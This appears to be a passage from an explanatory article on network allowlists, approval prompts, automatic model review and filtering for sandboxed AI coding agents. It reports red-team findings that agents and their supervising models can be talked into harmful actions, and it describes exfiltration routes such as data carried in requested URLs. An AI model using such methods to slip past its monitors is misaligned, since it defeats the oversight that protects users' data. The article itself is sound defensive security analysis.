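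A reviewer spends 12 minutes on a new destination. If someone later requests the same one for another project, the reviewer can reuse the notes and needs only 4 minutes. Every entry expires after a year, and the reviewer then spends 3 minutes confirming that nobody needs it any more. The table shows the monthly work once the lists reach a steady size. In the last column, popular destinations go into a preset that all projects share, and the rest go into separate lists.

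| | One shared list | Separate lists | Separate lists plus a preset |
|---|---|---|---|
| New reviews | 25 × 12 = 300 min | 25 × 12 = 300 min | 25 × 12 = 300 min |
| Repeat reviews | 0 | 15 × 4 = 60 min | 0 |
| Expiry checks | 25 × 3 = 75 min | 40 × 3 = 120 min | 25 × 3 = 75 min |
| Total per month | 6.25 hours | 8 hours | 6.25 hours |
| Added destinations open to each project | 300 | 24 | 72 |

Separate lists take 1.75 hours more a month to maintain than the shared list, but they leave each project with 24 open destinations instead of 300. The extra time comes entirely from the 15 repeat requests, so separate lists would take no longer if no two projects needed the same destination.

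Delays to developers could matter more than the reviewer's time. If each refusal delays a developer by 20 minutes, the 15 repeat requests add another 5 hours a month. The preset avoids most of this delay if the reviewer can tell early which destinations will be popular. Some repeat requests would still arrive before the reviewer had moved a destination into the preset.

A shared list may also need more careful review, because each entry opens a destination to all 20 projects. If the extra care adds more than 4.2 minutes to each new review, the shared list takes more of the reviewer's time than separate lists would.

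### Blocking a request, with or without an explanation

Every list will sometimes omit a destination that an agent requests. The simplest response is to drop the connection without a message. The program then waits until it times out, and neither the agent nor the user can easily tell whether the sandbox blocked the connection or the server is broken.

When Copilot's firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request, the page where people review the agent's proposed changes. The warning includes the blocked address and the command that tried to contact it. The agent keeps working after the block, and the person who reads the warning is already checking its work.

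The explanation arrives too late to help the current run, so the agent may need to repeat the task after somebody adds the host. The reviewer shouldn't treat the warning as a recommendation, because an attacker who caused the request may have chosen a domain name that looks like part of the project.

### Asking a person

Claude Code's prompts about new domains can keep a task from failing, but only if someone is there to answer. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox starts with no permitted domains, so a user who lists none in advance gets a prompt for each new domain.

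Frequent prompts cause what Anthropic calls approval fatigue, where users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic introduced its sandbox partly to reduce these prompts. Claude Code prompts the user before running most commands without a sandbox, but inside one it can run a command without asking if the command stays within the file and network limits. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use.

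That figure covers file and network limits together, so the allowlist's share is unknown. The announcement doesn't include the number of users, the length of the trial or the kinds of task. The figure also measures only interruptions. If 100 prompts became 16, users had less to read, but it's unknown whether they read the remaining prompts more carefully or whether fewer harmful actions took place. Anthropic wrote that sandboxing "safely" reduces prompts, but published no measurement of safety alongside the figure.

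The reduction in prompts also depends on a setting. In the current version, users can keep the regular prompts or have sandboxed commands approved automatically, and the sandbox enforces the same restrictions either way. Automatic approval removes the prompts, and the restrictions make it less risky.

NVIDIA's red team warns about the same habit of approving without reading, and about approvals that persist. It says that letting an agent repeat an action freely after a user has approved it once "is not an adequate control", and it wants a fresh decision each time. For example, a developer might approve a code host so that the agent can download a library. If the approval persists, a manipulated agent can later upload private code to the same host.

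The two warnings conflict. If an agent makes 40 requests to five unlisted hosts, the user sees 5 prompts if approvals persist and 40 if every request needs a new one. Forty prompts would encourage the habit that NVIDIA wants to avoid. NVIDIA's answer is to put routine destinations on a tightly limited allowlist, so that prompts are rare. Codex has an intermediate option that lets a user approve a type of action for the current session, but a long session can leave a host accessible for hours.

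### Automatic review

A second AI model can answer approval requests in the user's place, so the user doesn't have to stop for each routine one. In OpenAI's Auto-review mode, Codex sends the planned action and recent context to a reviewing agent. The reviewer can approve actions it judges low-risk, and riskier ones if the user has given enough authorisation.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts probably concern safe commands. Anthropic also says that automatic review matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested.

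According to a blog post from the software vendor Hyrax, human testers in Anthropic's comparison blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These figures are second-hand, they concern commands in general rather than network destinations, and the original comparison comes from the company that makes the classifier. If the figures are accurate, tired users provide very little protection.

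An 89% block rate would still be low for a security boundary. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one got through would be about 69% (1 − 0.89¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and if the agent keeps trying blocked actions, Claude Code eventually asks the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that the classifier may allow some risky actions and block some harmless ones, and still recommends isolated environments.

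NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the company's red team repeatedly persuaded agents and the models supervising them to accept harmful actions by making the actions look legitimate. Strict limits on outbound traffic slowed the team down and made its attacks less reliable. NVIDIA therefore recommends fixed network rules as the first line of defence, with model-based review as an addition.

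These positions are compatible if the automatic reviewer replaces a person who would have clicked "approve" anyway, but they conflict if it replaces the allowlist. A policy that sends every unlisted request to a model no longer denies by default in the strict sense, because the outcome depends on the model's judgment.

### Letting only administrators extend the list

In Claude Code, a developer's settings can permit domains beyond those the company allows. An administrator can prevent this by enabling `allowManagedDomainsOnly`. Claude Code then ignores the developer's additions and blocks unlisted domains without prompting the developer.

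Copilot offers a similar choice. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) says that organisation administrators can maintain a common list and decide whether repository administrators may add to it. By default, each repository's administrators decide.

OpenAI's internal policy for Codex is less strict. Administrators allow expected destinations and block some others outright, and unfamiliar domains need approval. A published sample allows a Microsoft login host and OpenAI's own subdomains and blocks pastebin.com, a text-sharing site. Users can't override the administrators' requirements, but they don't have to wait for an administrator every time they need a new site. OpenAI uses its logs to track how often the sandbox blocks or prompts and where the settings need adjustment, though it hasn't published the rates.

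| Response to an unlisted request | Who decides | Effect on the run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent block | Nobody, until someone investigates | It waits, then fails or tries elsewhere | The refusal looks like a fault |
| Explained block | A person, afterwards | It continues without the destination | The task may need a second run |
| Human approval | The user, during the run | It pauses | Users approve out of habit |
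| Automatic review | A model | It continues after a short check | An attacker may mislead the model |
| Administrators only | Security staff | It goes without the destination until they change the list | Slow additions |

Blocking the request and explaining why is usually best for unattended work, since nobody is there to answer a prompt. Human approval works better when a developer is present and prompts are rare. If a leak would do serious damage, waiting for an administrator is reasonable.

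### Research agents and the open web

Some tasks have destinations that nobody can name in advance. Suppose a company asks an agent to find manufacturers of an unusual machine part and compare their prices. The agent has to search the web, open the sites it finds and follow their links. Audit mode doesn't help much, because the next search will lead to different sites. Asking a person to approve each site would mean dozens of prompts about companies the person has never heard of.

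**Cached content.** The agent can read stored copies of pages, as with the Codex search index described earlier. OpenAI requires this for its internal use of Codex. The agent sends no requests to the manufacturers' servers, so it can't send them data that way. Its search terms still go to OpenAI. In the machine-part example, the cache may have old prices or lack a small manufacturer's site.

A tool outside the sandbox can fetch live pages and return the text, while programs inside the sandbox remain behind the allowlist. Claude Code's web-fetching tool works this way, separately from its command sandbox. Downloaded code can't open its own connection to an unlisted server, but the agent can still choose which pages the tool requests, and a page's address can carry data out of the sandbox.

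The fetching tool needs its own policy and log, because its traffic may never pass through the sandbox's proxy. For this reason, Houlamy and colleagues disable web search and other tools hosted by the model's provider. Their relay forwards only the agent's requests to the model. An operator could instead let the fetching tool open only addresses that a search has returned, so that the agent can't open an address it composed itself. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends sending a browsing agent's traffic through a proxy that restricts both domains and content types. Such a proxy could accept web pages but refuse programs.

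**Keeping sensitive data elsewhere.** The operator can divide the work into stages, each in its own sandbox. The agent in the first sandbox browses freely but has no confidential files or credentials. It writes a report, which the operator passes to an agent in another sandbox that holds the company's private data and has no outside connection.

This works for the machine part if the browsing agent needs only a public specification. It works less well if the question itself is secret, for example because the part belongs to an unannounced product. The browsing agent can also use its open access to damage other people's systems, even when it has nothing to leak.

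**Context-aware filtering.** The remaining approach is to judge each message by its contents and purpose. Tran and colleagues, who include the network researcher Nick Feamster, place a separate program called a sidecar between each agent and everything it contacts. The sidecar handles a request in stages:

1. It intercepts the request before anything leaves.
2. A classifier decides whether fixed rules are enough to settle the matter.
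3. If not, another component gathers context, such as the sensitivity of the data, the user's intention and the agent's recent actions.
4. The sidecar allows the request, removes part of it, denies it or asks a person.

The rules draw on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. An agent may appropriately share medical details with a health service, but not with a restaurant that takes bookings. In the machine-part example, the sidecar could let the agent send a manufacturer the part's dimensions but remove the name of the unannounced product.

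Of the four approaches, only this one tries to let an agent use confidential information and unfamiliar sites in the same task, but it is also the least developed. Someone has to label the sensitive data and write the norms precisely enough for a program to apply. The researchers leave open how to do this, and how to handle agents that create other agents or start using new tools partway through a task. Their design covers outgoing messages, and they expect filtering incoming ones to be much harder because a hostile sender can hide or falsify the information the filter needs. Once data reaches an outside service, the sidecar can't control what the service does with it.

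Each approach keeps a different part of denial by default:

| Approach | What stays closed by default | Who selects the sites | What can still leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached content | The sandbox's network and all live sites | The cache's provider decides what is available | Search terms, to the provider |
| Separate fetching tool | Direct connections from programs in the sandbox | The agent, within the tool's rules | Data in the addresses it requests |
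| Separate browsing sandbox | The sandbox that holds private data | The agent | Whatever the operator tells the browsing agent |
| Context-aware filtering | Every connection without a specific permission | Fixed rules, a model or a person | Data that the filter misjudges |

Cached content is the safest starting point when slightly old pages are good enough. If the task needs current prices, a fetching tool can supply them without giving the sandbox wider network access. If the task involves private data, the operator can add a second sandbox to either arrangement, so that a mistake by the browsing agent exposes only that agent's instructions and notes.
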